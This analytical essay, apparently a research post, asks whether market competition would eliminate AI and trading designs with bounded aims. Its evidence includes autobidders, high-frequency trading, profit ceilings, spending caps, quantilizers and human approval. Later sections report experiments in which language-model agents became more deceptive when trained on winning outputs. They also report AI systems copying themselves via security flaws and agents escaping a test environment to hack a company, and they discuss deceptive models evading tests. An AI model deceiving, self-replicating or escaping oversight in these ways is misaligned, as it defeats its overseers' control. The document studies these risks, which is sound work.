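A competition can also remove differences in data and access. In 2024, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS held a contest called "Auto-bidding in Large-Scale Auctions", which attracted more than 1,500 teams. Every team had the same dataset, auction environment and basic bidding programs to start from, and the organizers ran nearly ten thousand evaluations. *AuctionNet* (2024) describes the simulated market used in the contest.

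Earlier simulators were less suitable for testing competition. In AuctionGym, for instance, each episode consists of a single decision, so the bidder never has to make a budget last. It also models auctions from one bidder's perspective and leaves out how the others affect that bidder. *AuctionNet* was built for contests among many agents, in which one agent's bids change what the others pay.

In such a contest, a team can't win by knowing more about readers or having a better route to the auction. Its result depends on the quality of its method, the effort it puts in beforehand and luck. The large number of entrants suggests that better methods can still help even when everyone has the same data. It doesn't show how much they would help in a real market, where a better method may matter less than an extra year of sales records.

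Recent work has concentrated on programs that learn from records of past bidding. *C2* (2026) adapts the decision transformer, a model that treats past situations, actions and results as a sequence and predicts the next action, and accounts for the advertiser's limits in training. *Iterative Scarcity-Guided Exploration* (2026) addresses the problem that these records may cover only a narrow range of bidding behavior, which prevents a program from learning how very different bids would have turned out. Collecting wider records means making unusual bids with real money, so research on better methods also depends on who has the data and the budget.

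The contest also doesn't test stopping rules, because the organizers gave every team the same task. Someone could use the same simulator to enter a program that stops after 100 sales, with the same data and budget as the others, but the scoring would largely decide the result in advance. If each further sale raises the score, stopping at 100 lowers the program's score whenever it could have made another sale within its limits. A fairer test would follow the advertisers afterwards and record which stayed in business and which kept using the program.

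### Who chooses the limits?

Some autobidding software belongs to advertising platforms and some to independent companies. Aggarwal and colleagues report "strong adoption" of this software and call it a critical tool for many advertisers, but they give no percentage. They work for Google, which sells such software.

The advertiser chooses the size of its limits, for example a budget of $1,000 a day or a target cost of $40 per sale. The company that owns the software decides which kinds of limits are available. The limits may therefore persist because advertisers want them, or because advertisers accept them when the software offers no alternative.

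The first explanation is more convincing for budgets. A budget is a simple way for a firm with finite money to control a program that makes thousands of purchases nobody checks. An advertiser would want this protection whoever wrote the software. Knight Capital's losses show what can happen when a program keeps buying with no working limit on the total.

Targets are harder to explain. Aggarwal and colleagues note that maximizing profit requires the advertiser to state the value of a click or a sale in money, which can be difficult. That difficulty is a good reason to ask for a target cost per sale, but not for a target return, which requires the advertiser to have already put a value on its sales. An advertiser that can say a sale is worth $50 could tell the software to maximize value minus cost, but none of the three products in the survey does this.

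The platform's interest could help explain the gap. Software that maximizes value keeps buying until it reaches a limit, whereas a profit maximizer stops when the next click costs more than it is worth. In the four-click example, the profit maximizer spends 15 and the software with a target of 1.4 spends 27. But the software with a target of 4 spends only 2, so the platform gains only from loose targets. We can't say whether the menu increases spending overall without knowing which targets advertisers choose.

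An advertiser that states a limit may still want as much profit as possible. In the same example, any target from about 1.5 to 2 leads the software to buy three clicks and earn 15, as a profit maximizer would. The advertiser only has to find the right target and update it as prices change. If prices doubled to 4, 8, 18 and 24, a profit maximizer would buy two clicks and earn 8, while software with a target of 2 would buy one and earn 6. Frequent changes to targets as prices move would suggest that advertisers are using them to maximize profit. An advertiser that wanted only a certain amount of profit would be more likely to cut its budget after a good month.

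A platform could test the two explanations by adding new options, such as "maximize profit" or "stop after 50 sales". Most advertisers would keep the present limits if they want them, but many would switch if they use them only because the platform offers no alternative. Independent bidding companies could already offer such options for ads on open websites, which is some evidence that the platform's menu is not the only reason. But an advertiser might prefer an independent company's objective and still get worse results with it if the company lacks the platform's data.

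When advertisers all use the same bidding design, competition among them does little to select between designs. Suppose two shoe shops buy ads through one platform's autobidder, and the shop with the better sales records or the higher profit margin drives the other out of business. The same code bid for both shops, with a budget and a target for each.

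## Are speed, data and capital what a harder optimizer buys?

Harder optimizers probably acquire some of the speed, data and capital that help firms win in these markets, but firms with modest aims have reasons to acquire them too. A critic could argue that goal aggressiveness leads firms to build up these assets, although the evidence so far has been read as if the two were competing explanations for success. On this account, a firm that is never satisfied with its profit builds microwave towers, buys data and reinvests its earnings, and a firm content with last year's profit falls behind it. If so, a regression that holds speed fixed leaves out the part of ambition's effect that comes through speed.

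### Total and direct effects

The critic's causal chain is

ambition → spending on speed and data → higher rank → more profit → more capital to spend

Suppose three trading firms run identical programs, and each would earn $10 million a year with an ordinary connection. A faster connection costs $4 million a year and brings in an extra $9 million. The first firm's owners are satisfied with $10 million and don't buy it. The second firm's owners want as much as they can get, so they buy it and earn $15 million. The third firm's owners would also settle for $10 million, but they inherited a contract for the faster connection and kept it, so they earn $15 million too.

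The direct effect of ambition is the difference it makes between firms with the same connection. Here it is zero, because the second and third firms earn the same. The total effect includes what ambition does by changing the connection, and comparing the first two firms puts it at $5 million. In general,

total effect = direct effect + (effect of ambition on speed × effect of speed on profit)

The Swedish performance regression controlled for speed, so even if it had included a measure of ambition, it would have estimated only ambition's direct effect, leaving out any effect that works through speed. Estimating the total effect requires controlling for what the firm had before its ambition could change anything, especially its starting capital, but not for speed.

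The critic is right about the regression, but the first link in the chain is weaker than it looks. Wanting unlimited profit doesn't always lead a firm to reinvest it. In Dutta and Radner's model, firms that maximize the value of their dividends keep only a limited reserve. A firm with a modest profit target may also need speed to reach it. In the model by Budish and colleagues, a firm whose rivals have all bought faster connections earns 40 cents per news event if it buys one too, and nothing otherwise, so a satisficer with a target of 30 cents would also buy one.

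### Firms, programs and settings

Even if ambition explains which firms build the towers, those firms' programs may not pursue their goals any harder than other firms' programs do. Markets select among firms, firms select among algorithms, and engineers select among an algorithm's settings, such as its position limit. A trait that succeeds at one of these levels need not spread at the others.

Suppose a relentless firm and an easygoing one each run ten trading programs. The relentless firm runs simple market makers with strict position limits and little computation per decision, because simple programs are fast and limits protect its capital. The easygoing firm runs elaborate programs with much looser limits. The relentless firm reinvests its profits and expands to 90 programs, while the easygoing firm stays at ten. Competition has favored the relentless firm, but it has also raised the share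 of simple programs with strict limits from 50% to 90%.

The levels could also reinforce one another, for instance if relentless firms loosened their programs' limits wherever the law allowed. Firms keep these limits private, so outsiders can't tell which pattern is more common.

### What success reveals about motives

A firm's success may not be evidence of its ambition either. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, compares competition to a race won by the relatively fastest "even if all the competitors loaf". He imagines thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has gas stations. Soon only the travelers on that road are still moving, and they look farsighted. A trading firm that happened to lease a good tower site early could similarly look ambitious.

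Luck can also last a long time. In an example that Alchian takes from the mathematician Émile Borel, a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its players are first tied again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs are still playing. A firm's long life is therefore weak evidence of skill or drive unless we know how many firms started. This kind of luck doesn't explain the leading firms in Sweden, though, because their revenue was fairly persistent, whereas one month's coin tosses don't predict the next month's.

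Profitable firms may also have room to try less hard. Virtu, a firm in Baron and colleagues' sample, reported one losing day in 1,238 trading days in a prospectus they quote. If survival requires only positive profits, a firm with that record could probably pass up many opportunities and stay in business.

Alchian adds that firms imitate whatever successful firms have in common, so fast connections can spread to firms with no unusual ambition. But he doesn't argue that motives are irrelevant. He separates the chance that a type of behavior appears from the chance that it survives. Ambition could affect whether it appears, since ambitious firms may build more towers and try more sources of data, and so discover more of what pays, even if a tower earns the same whoever built it.

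### Who bought the faster connection?

If spending on speed separates ambitious firms from contented ones, firms that decline a faster connection should become less competitive. The Stockholm exchange's September 2012 upgrade allows a rough test, because only about half of the affected members upgraded immediately. Brogaard, Hagströmer and colleagues obtained the exchange's list of subscriptions for *Trading Fast and Slow* (2013). By December 2012, 19 of the 58 colocated accounts had the new connection, 22 had the next fastest and 17 had the basic one.

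The researchers compared the four weeks before the upgrade with four weeks in October. Shares of trading volume changed as follows, in percentage points:

| Accounts | Taking quotes | Posting quotes |
|---|---|---|
| Colocated, with the upgrade | +1.4 | +2.3 |
| Colocated, without the upgrade | +3.4 | −2.3 |
| Not colocated | −4.8 | no clear change |

Averaged over taking and posting quotes, the accounts with the upgrade gained nearly two percentage points of market share, and the colocated accounts without it gained about half a point. Those without it lost share in posting but gained more in taking. Prices also moved further in their favor than before in the ten seconds after they took a quote. For the accounts with the upgrade, that movement mostly shrank.

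Brogaard and colleagues interpret this as specialization. The fastest connection helps a program react to changes in the exchange's own order book. News about a company or the economy travels more slowly and needs different algorithms, so a firm that trades on such news may gain little from saving a few more microseconds.

In a summary of the published version, Brogaard and colleagues report that the buyers were mainly market makers, who have quotes to protect. A firm's line of business may therefore explain its choice at least as well as its desire for profit does. The buyers also seem to have been the fastest traders already, because prices moved the most after they traded against others' quotes, even before the upgrade. This is equally consistent with lasting ambition and an inherited lead.

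This test covers only a few weeks and measures market share, not profit. It can't show which choice paid better over several years.

### Did the spending come before the success?

The trading firm GETCO had high revenue before it spent heavily, the opposite of the order we would expect if ambition works through spending. In the public accounts that Baron and colleagues collected, GETCO had trading revenue of $955 million in 2009 and spent 4.5% of it, about $43 million, on communications and data processing. By 2012 it was spending about $91 million, while its revenue had fallen to $527 million. Virtu had more revenue that year, $582 million, and spent only about $55 million on the same items.

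GETCO might have earned less without the extra spending, and a firm's accounts don't show whether it spends to get ahead or to keep its place. Buying a connection also doesn't guarantee a better rank, since firms may differ in how well they can use it. In December 2012 GETCO agreed to merge with Knight. The merger created a much larger firm, but it followed Knight's accident and GETCO's decline, so it is poor evidence that relentless reinvestment creates scale.

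Firms that start trading a new stock provide another check, because they have chosen to expand but have no established position in that stock. In Sweden, firms in their first month in a stock earned about 1,900 kronor a day less from it than established firms did. Their daily chance of abandoning the stock was 1.4 percentage points higher, which adds up to roughly a one-in-four chance of leaving over 21 trading days. An established position seems to have mattered more than a willingness to expand. However, some newcomers may have been large firms trying one more stock, and Baron and colleagues also cite trade secrets and restrictive employment contracts as barriers to new firms.

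### Capital that buys search

Trading firms now also spend heavily on search effort, which is part of goal aggressiveness. The search can take place in advance, during training, as it did for Cismaru's network. A live program can then use a model that was trained for weeks on GPUs, chips that perform many calculations at once.

新浪财经's *简街等高频交易商已不仅限于拼速度 还要“豪赌”算力以防淘汰* (2026) cites an estimate that high-frequency firms' spending on computing has grown by as much as 20 times in four years, or slightly more than doubled each year. In October 2026, McMurray's *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked* compiled the firms' own descriptions of their equipment. XTX Markets claims more than 25,000 GPUs, up from 20,000 in 2024, while Jane Street claims tens of thousands and Quadrature 2,000. GPU counts are only a rough guide to search effort, because firms also rent computing power.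 Citadel Securities, for example, uses Google's chips, which it says are four times as powerful as GPUs and 30% cheaper.

Jane Street has the largest known contract. The firm will pay about $13 billion over five years for computing to train and run AI models, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Reuters in *Crusoe signs $13 billion AI cloud deal with Jane Street* (2026). That averages $2.6 billion a year, more than two and a half times GETCO's trading revenue in 2009. It is less than 7% of Jane Street's own trading revenue in 2025, which was a record $39.6 billion according to 杨, in *报道：Jane Street拟自建数据中心以应对算力短缺*.

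Jane Street also wants to build its own data centers, with another 100 to 200 megawatts of capacity, to train models for tasks such as predicting prices. Ron Minsky, its co-head of technology, says a shortage of computing power is holding back many experiments and new ideas. The firm can therefore turn capital fairly directly into search effort.

This reverses part of the critic's chain. If capital buys search effort and search effort raises profit, a regression that holds search effort fixed understates the value of capital. Jane Street's record year came before the $13 billion contract, so earlier success helped pay for the extra search. But the firm already had large computing clusters, which may have contributed to that success. Its trading revenue more than doubled in the first quarter of 2026, to $16.1 billion, but outsiders can't tell how much of the increase came from better models.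 Jane Street also holds some positions for hours or weeks, so its results are weak evidence about contests that last microseconds.

The spending also doesn't show what the firms want. 新浪财经 reports that most of these traders expect the market to eliminate them if they don't keep up, even though costs are rising and any advantage fades quickly. A firm that wanted only to survive would therefore spend too. Some of the money also helps attract researchers, and Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds expand AI research investment amid intensifying talent war* describes firms expanding their AI laboratories and their funding of academic research. Whatever the motive, a firm can still put a strict position limit on a model that took weeks to train.

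### Data that would separate the explanations

Researchers would need records that follow firms from their founding, including firms that failed, and that show each firm's starting capital, the share of profit it reinvested, its spending on connections, data and computing, and its later speed rank. If the critic is right, among firms that started with equal capital, those that reinvested more should have later risen in speed rank. The reinvested share is an imperfect measure of ambition, because a patient firm with a modest goal might also reinvest a lot.

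Windfalls could help separate the effects of ambition from those of capital. Suppose several firms make a large gain by luck. If only a shortage of capital had held them back, most should spend the money on faster connections or more computing. If ambition makes the difference, the firms that had reinvested most of their profits before the windfall should spend a much larger share of it on these things than the others do.

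An exchange could also assign a few faster connections by lottery. Comparing winners with losers would show what speed is worth to a firm regardless of its ambition. Counting the losers that then paid for another fast route would show how much ambition affects which firms get speed.

The best experiment on search effort would take place inside a firm like Jane Street, which has more ideas than its computers can test. The firm could choose at random which of several equally promising projects receive extra training time, then compare the profits of the resulting programs. The programs would all have the same owner, data, connections and trading capital.

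## Would competition remove AI designs with bounded aims?

Competition would probably remove some bounded designs but not others, because some bounds put a program at a much greater disadvantage. A program that waits for a person to approve every trade can't win a race that lasts microseconds. A program that stops for the day once it has made $50,000 gives up some income, but until then it can be as fast as any other. This difference between bounds is missing from the argument from competition.

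### Slow approval and limited goals

The argument is that AI designs with bounded aims will disappear because programs that optimize harder will beat them. But a well-known example of who wins is about delay rather than limits on what a program seeks.

Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives the example of a human overseer. It relies on Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a process helps less as the other parts take up more of the total time. If a person accounts for half of a trading algorithm's latency, speeding up the rest can at most double the algorithm's speed. If the person accounts for 90%, the limit is 1/0.9, or about 11% faster.

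The goal makes no difference to this calculation. Suppose one firm wants unlimited profit but has a trader approve each order, while another has a daily profit target and lets its program trade alone. Until it meets its target, the second firm reaches every outdated quote first. Competition here selects against slow approval, not against limited goals. Gwern even notes that replacing the person with an AI that is faster or cheaper but worse in many other respects may be profitable, in which case competition could favor the weaker optimizer.

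The essay also has an argument that doesn't depend on delay, with the same form as Hendrycks's argument about side-constraints. An AI that can act can also choose only to give advice, so its best option is at least as good as that of an AI that can only advise. Gwern adds that the AI needs enough data to learn when not to act. But this argument shows only that a limit can't improve an agent's best option, not how much worse the limit makes it. The argument applies equally to a rule that costs a firm 0.1% of its profit and one that costs 90%, but competition would affect firms with those rules very differently.

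### What four bounds cost

| Bound | Time | Data and capital | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ceiling on the goal | Almost none | Less profit to reinvest | Whatever the program could have earned above the ceiling |
| A spending cap | Almost none | Some capital may sit idle | The profit on purchases beyond the cap |
| Sampling among good actions | Little, if the program already scores its options | Examples of ordinary actions | The gap between the best action and a typical good one |
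| Human approval of each action | From a fraction of a second to hours | Reviewers' wages | Missed opportunities, minus prevented mistakes |

To apply a profit ceiling, the program has to compare two numbers, which it can do between races rather than during them. The cost depends on where the ceiling is set. Suppose a program could earn $40,000 on nine days out of ten and $200,000 on the tenth, for an average of $56,000 a day. A daily ceiling of $200,000 would cost nothing, one of $100,000 would cost 18% of average profit, and one of $50,000 would cost 27%.

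The owner can avoid even this cost by applying the ceiling to one task at a time. An agent told to find a flight for under $400 can stop when it finds one, and the owner can immediately give it another task. Such ceilings could easily survive competition, but they would not limit what the owner's agents do in total.

A spending cap is also quick to check. Checking it before each order adds some delay, but if the law requires every firm to have a cap, the firms' speed ranking needn't change. The cap costs little when the program can rank its opportunities by profit. If four purchases of $100 would earn $50, $30, $10 and $2, a $300 cap would forgo only $2 of the possible $92, and a $200 cap would forgo $12.

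A quantilizer is an AI design that picks at random from, say, the best tenth of its available actions instead of always taking the one with the highest score. It is meant to avoid extreme actions, which may score highly only because of a mistake in the objective. If 100 possible actions would earn $1, $2 and so on up to $100, a random choice among the top ten earns $95.50 on average, 4.5% less than the best. If one action earns $100 and the others at most $10, the same rule earns no more than $19 on average. Random choice therefore loses little when many actions are nearly as good as the best, but it loses most of the profit in a race where the only profitable action is to buy at the old price before it changes.

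Human approval is the biggest handicap of the four in fast markets. Even a person who decided in a quarter of a second would take about three million times as long as the 84 nanoseconds that Eurex's data indicated. In advertising, approving 20 million bids a second at that pace would take five million people working without a break.

In slower work, approval can add very little time. A ten-minute review adds 2% to a task that takes an agent eight hours. If a better agent does the task in ten minutes, the same review doubles the total time. The pressure to drop the review therefore grows as AI improves. Reviewers may also make the result worse. Gwern describes how people playing chess with computer assistance at first contributed a great deal but later lost games through their own mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

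A firm can reduce the delay by requiring human approval only for high-stakes decisions. If an agent makes 1,000 decisions a day and ten of them wait ten minutes for approval, the average delay is six seconds per decision. That would still be far too slow for trading, but not for most office work.

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, distinguishes how well an AI system performs, how much it costs to build and run, and how soon it can be ready. One of his examples is a bounded design that deliberately avoids having a big effect on the world. He guesses that it would be cheap and fairly quick to develop, and would perform competitively in an economy that AI agents gradually take over. He expects it to do badly in a struggle between powerful factions, because an adviser to a world leader has to have an impact to be useful. He calls these judgments "hot takes", but they illustrate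 how a bounded design that survives commercial competition could still fail in a conflict.

Kokotajlo adds that competition takes time to remove a design with a small disadvantage. If bounded designs start with half of a market and lose 1% a year relative to their rivals, they still have 47% after ten years and 27% after a hundred. At 10% a year, their share falls to 26% in ten years.

### Bounds that disappear along with something else

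A bound can become rarer even if it doesn't put an agent at a disadvantage. Suppose 100 firms each run an AI agent, and half of the agents have a ceiling on their goal. Cautious designers tend to add several safeguards at once, so 40 of the 50 agents with a ceiling also need human approval, compared with ten of the 50 without one. Competition then eliminates every agent that needs approval. Only ten of the 50 survivors have a ceiling, so the share has fallen from 50% to 20%.

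The argument from competition is strongest here, because in Gwern's example competition could eliminate designs with limited goals just because their approval step is slow. But a designer can prevent that by removing the approval step and keeping the ceiling on the goal. The danger is greater when two traits are linked by the way a model works.

Pilgrim and colleagues' language-model market had a link of this kind, since accuracy fell to 10% when only tokens had a price. Selection didn't create the link, because token use and accuracy had a correlation of 0.78 even in the control market. The model apparently needed to write out its working to get long sums right.

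The agents couldn't have planned this decline, because they had no memory, received no feedback and weren't given the payment rule. The model that rewrote their instructions wasn't given the rule either. Selection alone produced prompts such as "You are a silent calculator" in the market that charged for tokens. In the market that fined wrong answers, where accuracy rose to 94%, prompts told agents to double-check their calculations.

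In the control market, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. This could be chance, since there were only ten runs, but rewriting may also have tended to make prompts more elaborate. If so, some of the rise to 94% would have happened without selection. Final accuracy in both markets still differed significantly from the control's.

Traits can also spread because they happen to be in a prompt that succeeds for other reasons. In eight of the ten runs that charged for tokens, every agent in the final population descended from a single one of the 20 founders, so anything else in that founder's prompt had a good chance of spreading too. If half the founders had started with a harmless spending cap, the cap could have disappeared in some runs just because the founder with the shortest answers didn't have one.

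The collapse in accuracy depended on customers who paid for wrong answers. If the researchers had charged for tokens and also fined agents 500 units for each mistake, the typical agent from the end of the accuracy market would have lost 373 units a round, and the typical agent from the token market would have lost 510. The more accurate agent would therefore have lasted longer. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest testing markets that price both accuracy and token use.

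Their experiment used one model and one kind of arithmetic problem, and the researchers adjusted the mutation instructions, population size and number of rounds in a pilot. The agents didn't trade or communicate. None had a ceiling or a spending cap, so the experiment didn't test whether selection would remove one. It shows that selection can erode a trait nobody assigned a value to, but it can't show how often this would happen in real markets.

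### When a rule to be truthful wears away

Two other experiments come closer to testing a limit on behavior, because they concern truthfulness. In one task from *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), a language model wrote competing sales pitches for the same product. Twenty simulated customers chose between them, and the researchers trained the model on the winning pitches. They tested two small models, Qwen and Llama, and two training methods.

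Llama, trained with the method that also taught it to predict customers' comments, beat its untrained version in 55.9% of sales contests. The share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. Real people also preferred the trained model's descriptions in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. Harmful behavior rose in 18 of 20 comparisons across the sales, election and social media tasks, even though the models were explicitly told to stay truthful.

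The harm didn't closely follow success, however. One version of Qwen won only 50.1% of its sales contests against the untrained model, yet its rate of misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. On social media, Qwen's disinformation nearly tripled, to 4.79% of posts, while Llama's fell from 7.78% to 5.53% even though Llama won more readers. Training on what wins can weaken a rule that nobody meant to remove, but in this experiment the effect was uneven and often small.

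In *Evolving Deception* (2026), Ying, Dai and colleagues had pairs of agents bid for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each agent had a private description of its real abilities, and another model chose the winner from the agents' public statements. Afterwards, an agent could review what had happened and rewrite its own instructions. When a Qwen model was allowed to deceive, its win rate rose from 12% to 56% after one rewrite, and its bids became more deceptive.

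Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, which means that rare honest agents couldn't spread in a population of deceivers. Their experiment can't establish this because it tested a single rewrite and had no population in which agents died out and successful ones multiplied. Deception was also common before any rewriting, when the six models made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of single-round sessions without permission to deceive. Permission made all six more deceptive but changed their win rates by at most four percentage points.

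Both experiments support Hendrycks's concern about side-constraints more than they support the claim about bounded goals, because an agent's honesty doesn't determine how many contracts it tries to win.

### Breeders and ecosystems

Biologists and philosophers disagree about whether AI systems are close to evolving in a way that people can't control. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, *PNAS*, April 2026) distinguishes two scenarios. In a "breeder" scenario, people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce. In an "ecosystem" scenario, systems reproduce in an open environment, and selection happens without anyone choosing its direction. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry and Friederich, 2025) made a similar distinction between domesticated and feral AI.

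If a program in an ecosystem copies itself and stops at 100 copies, it will leave fewer copies than a rival that never stops, so selection works directly against the stopping rule. In a trading firm, engineers decide how many copies to run, so a program with a profit target can have as many copies as one without, provided the engineers are satisfied with its results.

Boudry argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that AI development is still domestication. Müller and colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards an ecosystem. This system repeatedly selects a coding agent, has a language model modify it and tests the new version. Boudry replies that human designers chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents reproduce. He contrasts the system with Tierra, a simulation in which programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites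 and deception emerged in Tierra without anyone selecting for them.

Müller and colleagues object that nobody centrally controls the breeding when AI models are free to download. Users and competitors can modify them, and some will select for engagement or for evading filters. Boudry answers that thousands of people with different preferences also bred dogs and crops, and that this variety of preferences makes it less likely that everyone ends up with the same dangerous type. This is a reasonable argument that bounded designs would survive somewhere, but not that they would keep a large share of the market.

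Their other objection is that AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could help a system escape control. According to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from one of the authors' institutes, animal breeders selected for traits that didn't affect their ability to control the animals. Boudry points to chess programs, which far surpass grandmasters and are no harder to control than before. But a chess program can only choose moves, so the example isn't very reassuring about agents that can write code or spend money.

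The two sides also disagree about deception. Boudry says deception currently makes a model less likely to succeed, because AI companies retrain models that deceive. Müller and colleagues warn that imperfect control selects for whatever escapes it. Both effects can happen at once. Suppose ten of 100 models deceive and tests catch eight of them. Deceivers fall from 10% of the models to about 2%, but the tests can't detect the ones that remain.

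*PNAS* later published a letter from Boudry. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that developers will have to judge complex systems by their behavior and may therefore miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders managed for millennia without understanding genetics. But software is copied exactly, so a hidden defect in a popular AI model is present in every copy at once, whereas a hidden defect in one dog affects that dog and perhaps its offspring.

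Müller and colleagues also cite research in which AI systems exploited security flaws to copy themselves without explicit prompting, but acknowledge that evolution didn't produce this ability. A reader of Boudry's essay raised a related incident, in which agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Such an escape makes an ecosystem possible, but selection would begin only if escaped systems kept making copies that varied and passed on their differences.

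Both sides support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators also need a measurable way to tell when a system has become evolvable. For the question of bounded goals, the most useful thing to check would be who or what decides how many copies of a system run.

### Can a bounded agent copy its rivals' strategy?

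Even in open competition, an agent's goals might have little effect on its success if it can copy whatever works for others. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano called this the strategy-stealing assumption. In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrates it with a utilitarian and a paperclip maximizer that gather resources in the same way and differ only in what they finally do with them.

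An agent whose goal has a ceiling can copy its rivals too, at least until it reaches that ceiling. Suppose two agents earn 10% a year on their resources. One aims to make as many paperclips as possible but is impatient, so it spends half of each year's earnings on making them and grows by 5%. The other aims for a hundred times its initial resources and reinvests everything until it gets there. After 20 years, the bounded agent has 6.7 times its initial resources and the maximizer has 2.7 times. The bounded agent reaches its ceiling in year 49, and the maximizer doesn't catch up until year 95. As in the survival theorems, patience can matter more than an unlimited goal. A patient maximizer would match the bounded agent for 49 years and then pass it.

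Carlsmith doubts that the strategy-stealing assumption holds in general. His main counterexample is an agent with "locust-like" values, which aims only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Such an agent would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, while a paperclip maximizer would hesitate because it wants the galaxy for paperclips. Competition could therefore select against some maximizers as well as against satisficers.

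Other disadvantages he lists apply directly to bounded designs. An agent may refuse to lie or steal, stop to reflect when its rivals don't, or spend resources ensuring that its successors share its values. A ceiling on an agent's aims creates a different problem, because once the agent has enough, it no longer wants to copy a strategy of endless growth. It can still survive if it can protect what it has. In ordinary markets the law helps by stopping larger firms from seizing smaller ones' profits. In a war, an agent that stops growing may lose everything to one that keeps growing.

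Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require substantial limits on competition, at least from locust-like values. He also warns that the necessary control could become tyrannical or halt progress.

### Where general agents differ from trading programs

A trading program can do little more than send orders, cancel them or wait. The firm's owners buy the faster connection, so a program that stops at a profit target can be just as fast as one that doesn't. Hendrycks imagines companies letting AI agents spend from company accounts, direct other AIs and decide who works there. Such an agent might buy the faster connection itself, but it would have less reason to if it was already meeting its target. Its stopping rule could therefore also affect how fast it is.

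Side-constraints also cost an agent more when it has more choices. Suppose an agent earns $100 per task, and one task in 100 offers an illegal shortcut worth an extra $1,000. An agent that takes the shortcuts earns an average of $110 per task. If the authorities catch one violation in 20 and impose a $20,000 fine, the expected fine is $1,000 per shortcut, which cancels the gain. The amount an agent loses by obeying the law therefore depends partly on how well others enforce it.

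General agents, which do many kinds of work, may also have more ways to reinvest than a firm that wins £2 races. They could, for example, pay for more copies of themselves. If each copy earned enough to fund another every month, one agent would become 1,024 in ten months, and a design limited to ten copies would make up under 1% of the combined total. The agents would soon run out of customers or computers, but by then the design without a limit might already have most of both.

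Buyers can favor designs with bounded aims, because most of them want an agent to do a particular job within limits. Advertisers, for example, set a budget and a target. Boudry thinks companies, regulators and consumers already put strong pressure on developers to make AI obedient and helpful. But buyers select only for what they can observe and have a reason to care about.

Suppose an agent without a spending cap earns its buyer $110 a day but has a one-in-5,000 chance each day of causing an accident that costs $100,000, an expected loss of $20 a day. An agent with a cap earns $100 a day and has no such accidents. A buyer that pays for all the damage makes $10 a day more, on average, with the capped agent. If other people bear more than half of the damage, the buyer does better with the uncapped one. Even a buyer that would pay for all the damage has a 93% chance of seeing no accident in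 a year's trial, and the uncapped agent would then appear to earn 10% more.
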